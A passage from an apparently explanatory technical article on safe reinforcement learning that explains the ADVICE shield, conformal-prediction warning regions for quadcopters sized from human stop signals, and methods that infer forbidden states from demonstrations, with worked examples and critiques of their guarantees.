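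ADVICE trains on every combination of two labelled examples, so 2,000 labels yield about two million pairs. A network h compresses each example into two numbers, which are its position on a flat map. For examples x₁ and x₂ at a distance d = ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ on this map, the *contrastive loss* is

L = y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, m − d²)

Here y is 1 if the two examples have the same label and 0 if they don't, and m is a margin. Training minimizes the loss. With m = 1, two crashes at a distance of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, which falls as they move closer together. A crash and a safe example at the same distance have a loss of 0.75, which falls as they move apart and reaches zero at a distance of 1. The network also learns to reconstruct the original numbers from the position on the map, which discourages it from keeping only the label.

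Training moves the two crashes from slightly different angles closer together on the map, however far apart their sensor readings are, because both are labelled "unsafe". But the loss depends only on labelled examples, so it doesn't determine where the map will place a new kind of danger.

### A vote among five neighbours

When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds its position on the map and looks up the five nearest labelled examples. It allows the action if at least K of them are safe, with K normally set to 4. The researchers advise against values below 3, because the shield would then allow actions with more unsafe neighbours than safe ones.

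Suppose the car is close to an obstacle and has three possible actions:

| Action | Five nearest examples | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 2 safe, 3 unsafe | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Slight left | 3 safe, 2 unsafe | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Sharp left | 4 safe, 1 unsafe | allowed | allowed | blocked |

If the agent proposes to drive straight on, the shield rejects the action at every setting and looks for a replacement. It checks a grid of other actions, keeps those that pass the vote, and picks the one that the agent estimates will earn the most reward. With K = 3, that may be either left turn. With K = 4, it is the sharp left. With K = 5, the strictest setting, no action passes, so ADVICE lets the car drive straight on, which is the worst of the three options.

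Other shields handle this case more cautiously. The Road Runner blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, and the tabular shield switches to a default policy if the table forbids every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a backup policy takes over when the model predicts a possible violation. ADVICE has no backup policy because it starts with no knowledge of the task. In the experiments, a higher fixed K still led to fewer crashes and fewer completed tasks, so the fallback did not cancel the benefit of a stricter vote.

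The vote also does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, and ADVICE has no separate rule for unfamiliar states. Even a state far from every example on the map has five nearest ones, so ADVICE may allow an unprecedented action because those distant examples happen to be safe.

### Strictness that follows recent crashes

After each episode, ADVICE compares the crash rate over the last few episodes with the average over a longer period. It raises K by one if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation above that average, and lowers K by one if the recent rate is at least one standard deviation below it.

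For example, suppose the longer period is ten episodes with two crashes. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the limits are 0.6 and −0.2. If both crashes happened in the last two episodes, the recent rate is 1 and K goes up. If only one crash happened in those two episodes, the recent rate is 0.5 and K stays the same. K can't go down yet, because the lower limit is negative and a crash rate can't be. After ten episodes without a crash, both limits and the recent rate are zero, and K goes down. In one recorded run, K went up after a crash in episode 1,553 and came down again in episode 1,564.

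The conservative critic also adjusts its threshold according to the failure record, but it compares that record with a limit the designer chose. ADVICE compares the agent only with its own past, so it would hardly become stricter if an agent kept crashing in every second episode. It also always relaxes after a run of episodes without failures, even if its strictness prevented the failures.

The adjustment made little measurable difference to safety. Bethell and colleagues tried six combinations of recent and longer periods. In one, K changed 116 times in 1,000 episodes, and in another only about twice, staying at 3 for nearly the whole run. All six averaged between 50 and 58 crashes, and single runs varied by almost as much.

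### The long way round

The researchers tested ADVICE in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a car has to reach a goal, press the right one of four buttons, or drive in a circle, and the obstacles change position every episode. In a fourth, six fixed obstacles form a wall, with gaps in it, between the car and its goal. The comparison included plain DDPG, two methods that penalize crashes with an adjustable weight, the tabular shield and the conservative safety critic.

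Once it was switched on, ADVICE had about half as many crashes as the best earlier method. The conservative critic reduced crashes only slightly, which Bethell and colleagues attributed to sparse data, since the critic received a penalty only when the car crashed. In a fifth task, where hazards deducted points at every step without ending the episode, ADVICE did about as well as the methods designed for such penalties. Each training run took 12 to 24 hours with ADVICE, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the other methods.

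The plain DDPG agent and the agent with the tabular shield drove through a gap at the wall. An agent with a crash penalty did the same but kept farther from the obstacles. The agent with ADVICE drove all the way around. Avoiding the gap would be a false prohibition for a finished policy that could drive through it safely, but the gap was risky during training because the program adds random noise to the car's steering.

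The detour lowered the reward somewhat. The car earns reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal at each step, so it loses reward while driving away from the goal and regains it on the way back. Without discounting, a car that arrives earns the same total by either route, and it loses reward for good when it runs out of time. The researchers checked this by doubling the time limit in the task with random obstacles. The agent with ADVICE then reached the goal more often, and its reward came much closer to that of the other methods.

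They also built a shield in the task with random obstacles and moved it to the wall task. The shield worked from the first episode and cut crashes by more than half over 1,000 episodes. The sensors measure everything relative to the car, so an obstacle straight ahead gives similar readings in any layout. The test therefore supports generalization to new arrangements of the same obstacles, but it did not include any new kind of danger.

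### What the shield costs in accidents

The main comparison counts crashes only from episode 1,000, when the shield is switched on. This leaves out the crashes ADVICE learned from, although an appendix shows them. ADVICE and an unprotected agent have about the same number of crashes by that point, because both crash equally often in the first 1,000 episodes, but a method that offers some protection from the start has fewer.

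Let p be the crash rate of an unprotected agent and q the rate of a rival method, and assume that ADVICE crashes half as often as the rival once it is on. If the rates stay constant, the totals are equal after

N = 2,000 × p/q − 1,000 episodes

ADVICE catches up after 1,500 episodes if the competing method prevents a fifth of all crashes, and after 3,000 if it prevents half. The published runs lasted 2,000 episodes.

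Switching the shield on earlier avoids crashes at the start, but it leaves fewer examples to learn from, so the shield prevents fewer crashes later. A more careful driver would not solve this, because it would also supply fewer unsafe examples, as the well-behaved Pong agent did. For a real car, it is probably best to collect the crashes in simulation and then transfer the shield, provided the simulated readings are realistic enough.

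After episode 1,000, new crashes change K but not the map or the stored examples, so an agent with ADVICE can repeat a mistake, unlike the agent with the table. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield as new data arrive. The agent then has to explore beyond what the shield currently allows, which the paper describes as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

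### What the error bound assumes

Bethell and colleagues also give a theorem on how often ADVICE misclassifies a new state-action pair. The probability is at most

exp(−g²/(2σ²))

where g is the smallest distance on the map between any safe and any unsafe example, and σ is the standard deviation of random noise in the distances. If g is three times σ, the bound is about 1.1%.

The proof assumes that, apart from noise, a new safe pair is farther from the nearest unsafe example than from the nearest safe one by at least g. A gap of g between the stored safe and unsafe examples doesn't guarantee this. If a safe example is at 0 and an unsafe one is at 3, then g = 3, but a new pair at 1.4 is 1.4 from the safe example and 1.6 from the unsafe one, a difference of only 0.2. The shield would misclassify a safe pair at 1.6 even without noise, because it is closer to the unsafe example. The theorem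 therefore assumes that new pairs fall near stored examples of the same kind, and the shield's accuracy depends on whether they do.

The analysis also has smaller problems. The proof considers only the nearest example of each kind, not a vote among five. It also uses the variance of one noise term for the difference between two. With the correct variance, the bound for g = 3σ rises from 1.1% to 10.5%. A second theorem, that more varied data reduce the error exponentially, assumes that variety widens the gap. On a fixed map, more examples can only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged.

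### Checking the state before the action

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) uses a similar map to prevent false prohibitions. It builds on a 2020 method that learns from related tasks how desirable each action is, and treats an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state. This rule labels some action "unsafe" in nearly every state, even when there is no danger nearby. For example, if turning left and turning right each have a value of 0.9 and moving forward has a value of 0.8, the average is 0.87, so the method rejects moving forward and the agent turns on the spot.

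Doan and colleagues added a check of the state. Their network, trained with the same kind of contrastive loss as ADVICE, compresses an image of the grid into 50 numbers. The program compares the current state with ten unsafe states drawn from a store of up to 100. If the average distance is below 2.5, it applies the old rule to the proposed action. Otherwise it allows any action.

In three grid worlds with lava, the old method earned no reward because the agent stayed near its starting point. With the extra check, the agent reached the goal and explored the whole map. It entered the lava more often than the old agent but much less often than agents with no safety method. Each method ran only three times, and the new method's rewards varied widely in two of the three worlds.

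The average distance is a weaker test than ADVICE's nearest-neighbour test if the unsafe examples don't form a single cluster. A state identical to one stored example but 4 away from each of the other nine has an average distance of 3.6, so the program would skip the action check. The contrastive training is meant to prevent this by placing all unsafe states close together. Doan and colleagues trained the network in only one of the three worlds, and it separated safe from unsafe states well enough to be useful in the other two.

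The group behind ADVICE has since tackled excessive caution in safety critics. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) train a critic that is pessimistic mainly where its estimates are uncertain, and doubly so where the predicted cost is above average. For its most uncertain cases, it fills in a cost from the nearest cases about which it is confident. In the harder of two button-pressing tasks, with a cost limit of 5, the results were:

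| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative safety critic | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Critic with selective pessimism | 7.69 | 6.32 |

Selective pessimism recovered the reward that the other critics lost, at about the same cost as the conservative critic. Only the ordinary critic kept its average cost within the limit, but it earned a third of the reward.

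## A quadcopter warning region sized from human stop signals

The designer of ADVICE has to choose how many of five neighbours must be safe, but cannot tell from that number what share of dangers the shield will miss. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) instead choose what share of future accidents the forbidden region may miss, then compute the region's size from recorded accidents.

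A person watches flights of a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and stops any flight that looks unsafe. The program records the quadcopter's state at each stop as nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity. It treats every state within a distance r of a recorded stop as suspect and raises an alarm when the quadcopter enters one. This is the radius rule from the corridor with the pit, except that the designer no longer picks the radius. The observer can stop a flight before a collision, which makes the warning region start earlier.

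### How the recorded stops set the radius

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples so that a chosen share of future examples falls within it. It relies on a simple fact about ranks. Suppose N + 1 numbers come from the same source, so that every order is equally likely. The last number then has the same chance of being the smallest, the second smallest and so on, and it is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1). To make this probability at least 1 − ε, we need

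k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Feldman and colleagues apply this to distances. They measure the distance from each recorded stop to its nearest neighbor among the other recorded stops, sort these N distances, and use the k-th smallest as r. A new stop then lies within r of a recorded one with probability at least 1 − ε.

This skips a step, because a fair ranking would treat all N + 1 points alike. Each recorded stop would have to count the new stop, which isn't known in advance, among its possible neighbours. But an extra neighbour can never lengthen a distance, so leaving the new stop out makes r at least as large as it needs to be, and the guarantee still holds. The program can compute r once, before any flight, without setting aside any of its few stops to calibrate the threshold.

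Suppose a human stopped five flights along a corridor, at positions 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.5 and 6.0. The distances from each stop to the nearest other stop are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.5. If the region may miss a third of future stops, k is 4 and r is the fourth-smallest distance, 0.4, so the region covers 1.6 to 3.9 and 5.6 to 6.4. If it may miss only a sixth, k is 5 and r rises to 2.5, the distance from the isolated stop at 6.0 to its nearest neighbor. Because the same r applies around every stop, the region then covers everything from −0.5 to 8.5.

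In the main simulation, N was 25 and ε was 0.2. This gives k = ⌈20.8⌉ = 21, so r is the 21st smallest of the 25 distances, and the region catches at least 21/26, or 81%, of future stops. Setting r to the largest distance gives the lowest miss rate that 25 stops can guarantee, which is 1/26, or 3.8%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% would take 99 stops.

Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, had already built a warning system with a provable miss rate, but it required a numerical measure of safety. The method of Feldman and colleagues requires only human stop signals and some measure of distance.

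### From one state to a whole flight

The alarm checks every state of a flight, but successive states are too closely related for the ranking argument to apply to all of them. The argument only has to apply to the last state of a flight that the observer would stop. That state is a new stop point, so it falls outside the warning region with probability at most ε. An unsafe flight can pass without an alarm only if its last state is outside the region, so the probability of missing an unsafe flight is also at most ε.

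The original controller crashed in 52% of the recorded flights. With ε = 0.2, the probability that a flight crashes without a warning is therefore at most about 0.2 × 0.52, or 0.10. To lower this limit to 0.05, a user can set ε to 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

These figures are averages over all the sets of 25 stops the researchers could have collected, and a single set can do worse. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the exact spread of results across sets for the simpler form of conformal prediction, which calibrates on separate examples. With 25 calibration examples and ε = 0.2, about one set in eleven would catch less than 70% of future errors. Feldman and colleagues instead calibrate on the same points that define the region. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this form cannot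 guarantee coverage for a particular data set. In 1,000 repetitions on artificial data with 30 unsafe points, coverage mostly stayed close to the target, and it was closer with 60 and 120 points.

Under the guarantee, an alarm that sounds at the moment of collision also counts as a success. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) address this in a follow-up, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, by moving the labels back in time. They simulated an aircraft whose handling the pilot does not fully know, and counted a flight as unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They recorded the aircraft's behaviour a quarter of a second before each of 50 failures. During a new flight, the monitor predicts the state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with the predictions for those 50 cases. The share of failures without a timely alarm stayed below the chosen limit, and the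 monitor separated safe flights from unsafe ones better with the prediction step than without it.

What counts as a miss also depends on the observer. If the person never stops flights that pass under a ladder, the region will not include the ladder, and the guarantee will still hold. Feldman and colleagues suggest that when two people label flights, a region be built from each person's stops and checked for how many of the other person's stops it contains. If the two disagree, the system can raise an alarm in either region.

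### A limit on one kind of excess

The region can't be much larger than necessary in one respect. On average, it catches at most a share

1 − ε + 2/(N + 1)

of future stops, if no two pairs of stops are exactly the same distance apart. For 25 stops and ε = 0.2, this is 88%, so the region catches between 81% and 88%. The gap exists partly because two stops that are each other's nearest neighbours have the same distance, and the ranking cannot separate them.

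This upper limit applies only to dangerous states, so it does not limit how many safe states the region flags by mistake. Suppose a designer measured the distance between states by battery charge alone, and charge had nothing to do with crashing. A region that caught 80% of dangerous states would then also flag about 80% of safe states, and both bounds would still hold. A poor distance measure therefore leads to false alarms but does not raise the guaranteed limit on missed dangers.

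A designer can instead guarantee a limit on false alarms. The failure detector in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this, on the grounds that people won't use a system that keeps interrupting them. Its guarantee doesn't cover how many failures it detects.

### What safe examples add

A ball around a recorded crash extends equally far in every direction, even into space where many flights have passed safely. Feldman and colleagues therefore also use states from the flights that the observer didn't stop. The score of a new state x becomes

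s(x) = (distance to the nearest stop)² − (distance to the nearest safe state)²

and the system raises an alarm if s(x) is at or below a threshold r. The threshold comes from the same ranking as before, with this score in place of the plain distance. The miss-rate guarantee still holds, because the proof works for any measure of dissimilarity, even one that can be negative.

The corridor with the pit shows how the boundary changes. Its closest labels on either side of the edge are a safe one at 5 and an unsafe one at 8. Between them, the score is

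(x − 8)² − (x − 5)² = 39 − 6x

The x² terms cancel, so the boundary is a single point, at x = (39 − r)/6. With r = 0 it lies at the midpoint, 6.5, where the nearest-label rule put it. With r = 3 it moves to 6, and with r = −3 it moves to 7. Conformal prediction thus shifts the nearest-label rule's boundary until the region contains the chosen share of dangers.

With more dimensions, the squares cancel in the same way, so each pair of a stop and a safe state gives a flat boundary. The region around a stop is then a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, rather than a ball. Its boundary is closer to the stop where safe flights have passed nearby. The region can extend without limit where there are no safe examples on the far side of a crash.

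Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the safe examples and raises an alarm when a state is too far from all of them. It had the same guarantee but raised many false alarms, because new flights often started far from any recorded safe flight. This version forbids unfamiliar states, like the cautious rule in the corridor, whereas the balls permit them, like the radius rule. The combined version, which compares the two distances, had the fewest false alarms across the range of miss rates tested.

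### Obstacles and a gate

In the obstacle test, a simulated quadcopter started at a random point outside a group of four obstacles and had to reach the centre of the room. Its controller replanned the path at every step, without any information about the obstacles. The researchers collected flights until 25 had crashed, built the warning region with ε = 0.2, and ended any new flight that entered it. None of the 50 new flights crashed. About half would have crashed without the alarm, so it had to end many flights before they reached the goal.

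They then repeated the procedure with 20 fresh sets of 25 crashes and tested each region on 500 flights. At every setting of ε, the share of flights that crashed without a warning was within the bound.

The researchers also used the same data to compare the nearest-neighbour region with three standard classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A plain classifier doesn't let the user choose a miss rate, so they held back 10 of the 25 crashes to calibrate its threshold, which left 15 for training. At a given miss rate, the region had fewer false alarms than every classifier but one. A random forest that gave crashes and safe flights equal total weight did about as well as the region. But with 10 crashes for calibration, the lowest miss rate this forest can guarantee is 1/11, or 9%, compared with 3.8% for the region.

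In the other test, a neural network steered the quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights in a photorealistic simulation of a real room and stopped 45 of them because the quadcopter seemed unlikely to make it through. Each small colour image contains 7,500 numbers, so the researchers compressed the images in four ways before measuring distances. They built regions from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, chosen at random, and tested them on the rest.

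The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four kinds of compression, while false alarms varied. The theory predicts this, since the calibration corrects a poor distance measure by enlarging the region. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most, and a variant of it gave the fewest false alarms. A neural network trained on the safe flights did poorly, probably because it had too little data. The best choice depends on the task. In the flight-testing study, principal component analysis did badly, because a compression that preserves the present state well may discard information needed to predict the next one.

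### When flights stop resembling the recorded ones

The ranking argument requires new errors to come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the starting positions, the wind or the quadcopter's weight change, they may not. Using a result from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Feldman and colleagues show that the share of new errors inside the region is still at least

1 − ε − N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

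Here d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. (The published theorem has the inequality reversed, but the proof supports the direction given here.) The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. With 25 stops and ε = 0.05, a d of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 77%.

Only changes in where the errors happen affect the guarantee. If flights start farther from the obstacles but still crash in the same places at the same speeds, d stays at zero and the guarantee doesn't change.

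To test this, the researchers varied how often flights started in the upper half of the room, which determined which obstacles the quadcopter tended to hit. When all the recorded crashes came from flights that started in the lower half, the miss rate rose sharply as upper-half starts became more common among new flights. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% in every condition. The theoretical bound is far too loose in the second case. If all new flights start in the upper half, d can be as high as 0.75, and the formula allows a miss rate of 95%. Having some examples of each kind of crash in the record seems to matter much more than having them in the right proportions.

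### Why the quadcopter should not simply avoid the region

The guarantee covers only errors of the original controller. Forbidding the controller to enter the region, the obvious way to use it, creates a different controller, so the guarantee no longer applies. A controller that never enters the region can crash only outside it, so the region misses all of its crashes, whatever ε was.

Feldman and colleagues use the original controller for as long as possible. At each step, this controller plans 20 steps ahead. If the plan enters the region, a backup controller takes over. It finds the nearest recorded safe flight that never entered the region and steers towards it while avoiding the region. The original controller resumes once the quadcopter is close to that flight and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit. Until the first alarm, the quadcopter flies exactly as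 it did when the observer was watching, so the alarm remains calibrated.

They compared this with three alternatives, using 25 crashes, ε = 0.1 and 50 flights for each method:

| Controller | Flights that crashed |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Original, forbidden to enter the region | 32% |
| Original, with a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Safety critic that triggers a recovery policy | 50% |
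| Original until an alarm, then the backup | 14% |

When the region was forbidden or carried a penalty, the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of the obstacles. The January 2025 version of *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* attributes this to the added constraints, which concentrate the flights near the edges of the forbidden region, where collisions are more likely. The Road Runner agent needed training to find the gap in its blocker, but forbidding the region moved the quadcopter's crashes to places the region did not cover even though the controller learned nothing during these flights.

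The safety critic hardly helped. The researchers suspect that the recovery policy chose actions that the critic rated as safe only because its training data included nothing like them. The critic's original developers had trained it on several hundred unsafe examples and kept improving it as the robot practised.

The proof no longer applies once the backup is added. If every crash came from a missed alarm, the crash rate would be at most ε × 0.52, or about 5%, but the backup can also crash the quadcopter. The original controller also resumes control from places it might never have reached by itself, and its errors from there may not resemble the recorded ones. In the run with 50 flights, the crash rate was 14%. Over 20 data sets and 500 flights for each value of ε, the average was close to the 5% figure and kept falling as ε was lowered, while the alternatives barely improved.

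Feldman and colleagues report crashes for these tests, but not how much longer the flights took or how many failed to reach the goal, so it is unknown how much the backup's caution hindered the quadcopter.

### Thirty flights in a real room

For the hardware test, the researchers started with a controller that already avoided obstacles to some extent, because one that ignored obstacles crashed almost every time and left no safe flights for the backup to follow. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a model of the test room and stopped 52 because the quadcopter flew too low over a table or tried to go under it, passed through a ladder instead of around it, or came too close to a gate. The 5% rule applied again, with ε = 0.096.

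The quadcopter then flew 30 times in the real room, five times on each of six routes. It climbed higher over the table, went around the ladder and no longer got stuck near the gate. On some routes the original plan never entered the region, and the backup did not intervene.

The researchers also tracked the conformal *p-value* as a risk score during each flight. It is the smallest ε at which the current state would fall outside the region. A high value means the state closely resembles recorded errors, but it is not the probability of a crash. In simulation, the modified controller kept the score below the threshold of 0.096. In the real room, the score occasionally rose above the threshold, probably because the quadcopter did not move exactly as the model predicted. On one flight, the score jumped as the quadcopter headed for the middle of the ladder before turning aside.

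These flights show that the method works on real hardware, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. The researchers compared them only with simulated flights of the original controller. Thirty flights are also too few to check a 5% failure rate, since a controller that fails 5% of the time would still complete 30 flights without a failure about one time in five.

### Recalibrating after each change

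Other researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to a changed policy. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps a calibrated distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. Changing how the car drives also changes how the pedestrian walks, so the old distance may be too small. Their method updates the car's plan in rounds, each time measuring how far pedestrians stray from the prediction under the current plan and adding the largest shift in their path that the next plan could cause. If the measured distance is 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the car uses 1.5 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance to its threshold.

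This requires more data and a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the particular data they collected, not just on average. For a failure rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, their formula requires at least 150 runs in every round.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far a new policy can move from one known to be safe. It caps how much more likely the new policy may be than the safe one to take any given action. If the safe policy breaks a rule 2% of the time and the cap is a factor of three, the new policy breaks it at most 6% of the time. The method uses records from the safe policy to find a cap that keeps the risk within the user's limit. In one application, designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results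 because the system tried fewer designs that could not work. However, the method needs a safe policy to start from, and the quadcopter's controller crashed in half of its flights.

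## Prohibitions inferred from what demonstrators did not do

Often the only examples available show permitted behaviour. A delivery company may have thousands of recordings of careful drivers and none in which anybody had to intervene. Such recordings lack the marks that the quadcopter's observer made when flights went wrong. A state missing from them may be forbidden, useless for the task, or one the demonstrators never had occasion to enter. A rule that forbids every missing state treats all three kinds as forbidden, which is why the quadcopter's safe-only region raised so many false alarms.

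### A detour as evidence

Knowing what the demonstrator was trying to do helps in inferring what is forbidden. For example, suppose a demonstrator on a three-by-three grid can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and wants to take the shortest permitted path from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side. The straight path runs through the centre and has length 2. The demonstrator instead makes two diagonal moves through the top-middle cell, a path of length 2√2, or about 2.83. Only the straight path is shorter, and the centre is the only cell on it that the demonstrator avoided, so the centre must be forbidden.

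The demonstration gives no evidence about the remaining five untouched cells, because the four corners are no use for this trip and the path through the bottom-middle cell is as long as the one through the top.

If the grid is one column wider, two cells, A and B, lie between the start and the goal. A detour around both shows that at least one of them is forbidden, but not which. If another demonstrator with a different goal walks through B from bottom to top, then B is safe, so A must be forbidden.

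### From 33 million candidates to three

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It requires the quantity that the demonstrator was minimizing, such as path length, and a description of how the agent can move. Any path that scores lower on that quantity and obeys the known rules must break an unknown rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The algorithm generates such paths and searches for sets of unsafe cells that include at least one cell from every generated path and no cell that the demonstrator visited.

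They tried this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe set. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, candidate sets. Four demonstrations reduced the number as follows:

| Evidence used | After 1 demonstration | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrated paths and cheaper, unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

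If only the demonstrated paths are used, each newly visited cell halves the number of candidates. After four demonstrations, 17 cells are known to be safe and 8 are unvisited, leaving 2⁸ = 256 candidates. The more efficient paths that the demonstrators did not take show that six of those eight cells are forbidden. As with A and B, no task has a more efficient path that passes through just one of the other two cells. One or both must be forbidden, so three candidates remain.

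A demonstrated path is more informative than an unsafe one because it shows that every cell it crosses is safe. An unsafe path with three unknown cells rules out only the one in eight candidates in which all three are safe. With a single unknown cell, it rules out half. Chou and colleagues therefore prefer to generate unsafe paths by changing only a short stretch of a demonstration. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) instead treats the states on a better-than-demonstrated path as an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe ones, and uses a learning method designed for such mixtures.

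### Two defaults for undecided cells

The program tests each unvisited cell by assuming that it is safe and checking whether any remaining candidate still fits. If none does, every candidate forbids the cell, so it is certainly forbidden. Cells that only some candidates forbid remain undecided, and the agent needs a default for them.

A designer can choose to forbid only the cells that every candidate set forbids. If the method's assumptions hold, this default causes no false prohibitions, but it may miss dangers. The cautious alternative is to permit only the cells that no candidate set forbids. This misses no dangers, but it confines the agent to cells that somebody has demonstrated, because adding an unvisited cell to a candidate set never contradicts the evidence. The evidence requires only that each lower-cost path contain at least one forbidden cell. Reasoning about costs can therefore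 prove that a cell is forbidden, but never that an unvisited cell is safe. On the three-by-three grid, the cautious default forbids six cells, while the permissive default forbids one.

As a compromise, Chou and colleagues also tried picking the candidate whose neighbouring cells agree most often. In one simulation this recovered a U-shaped unsafe set exactly, but it comes with no guarantee. This preference for agreement is an inductive bias, which every learner needs in some form.

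Even with unlimited demonstrations, the method can prove only part of the unsafe set to be unsafe. A shorter path identifies a forbidden state only if every other state on that path is safe, so the path has to enter the unsafe set and leave it at the next step. The provable part is therefore an outer shell, no thicker than the agent's longest step. A complete shell would protect an agent that starts outside, because the agent could not jump across it. In practice the shell has gaps, for example along a long straight edge, where no shorter path enters the unsafe set for just one step.

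### When the detour had another reason

The inference goes wrong if the demonstrator avoided a place for a reason other than safety. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) note that if an expert makes unnecessary detours within the safe area, the learned constraint will also cover the safe states the expert bypassed.

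Chou and colleagues allowed for this when they collected demonstrations from people in a driving simulator. They treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it was at least 10% better than the person's own on the measure being minimized. For smaller improvements, they reduced the probability in proportion, so they assigned a path that was 5% better a 50% chance of being unsafe. On the three-by-three grid, the straight path is 29% shorter than the detour, so it would still be treated as certainly unsafe.

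Demonstrations have one advantage over accident records, which is that a skilled driver avoids both the pit and any position from which the car, at its current speed, could not stop in time. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of inferring prohibitions from what demonstrators avoid recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. The proof requires either demonstrations of several tasks or an expert who varies its behaviour in a particular random way. Under those conditions, the learned boundary would leave a fast agent enough room to stop, without anyone choosing a safety radius.

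The 2018 algorithm also needed an exact model of how the agent moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that learns this model from the demonstrations. The method makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results, and keeps the variants that should earn more reward than the expert did. It then trains a network to treat those variants as forbidden.

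In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.707, versus 0.425 for an earlier method that also had data from potentially unsafe behaviour. Robots that planned routes with the new maps spent 4% to 9% of the time in the unsafe area, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method.

Two approximations can make the learned prohibition too broad. First, the model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the variants go. It may predict a shortcut that does not exist, and the program would then forbid safe states along it. Second, a variant that outperforms the expert must break the constraint at some step, but training raises the average danger score over all its steps, which may include safe ones. Zhang and colleagues defend this with tests in which a large share of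 the states on such variants were unsafe.

### Several tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of a second task can help resolve ambiguity about what is prohibited. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to constraints learned by neural networks. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

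Their method repeatedly trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows, then changes the constraint to penalize whatever the policy does more than the expert. With a single task, this tends to produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. The policy acts partly at random during training, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, and each visit to a state the expert never entered pushes the constraint towards forbidding that state. With several tasks, one expert may use a corridor that another ignored. Because a single constraint has to fit all the experts, it can't forbid that corridor.

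Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. They had demonstrations of ten tasks with different starting points and goals. A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs did not work either. Taking the highest danger score keeps every false wall any network learned, and averaging probably fails because nine of the ten networks would mark a corridor that only one task uses as dangerous. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

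Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which such a constraint keeps an agent safe on a task that nobody demonstrated. One is that the demonstrations determine the constraint completely. This requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, so a grid with 25 cells and eight moves per cell would need 200. Obeying the constraint must also reduce each expert's reward, because an expert that loses nothing by obeying a rule provides no evidence of it. The researchers consider this condition unrealistic and also unnecessary, because the constraint only has to be right in places where some reward might lead the agent.

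The weaker condition is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of tasks required then grows in proportion to

log(|F|/δ) × (2T)²/ε²

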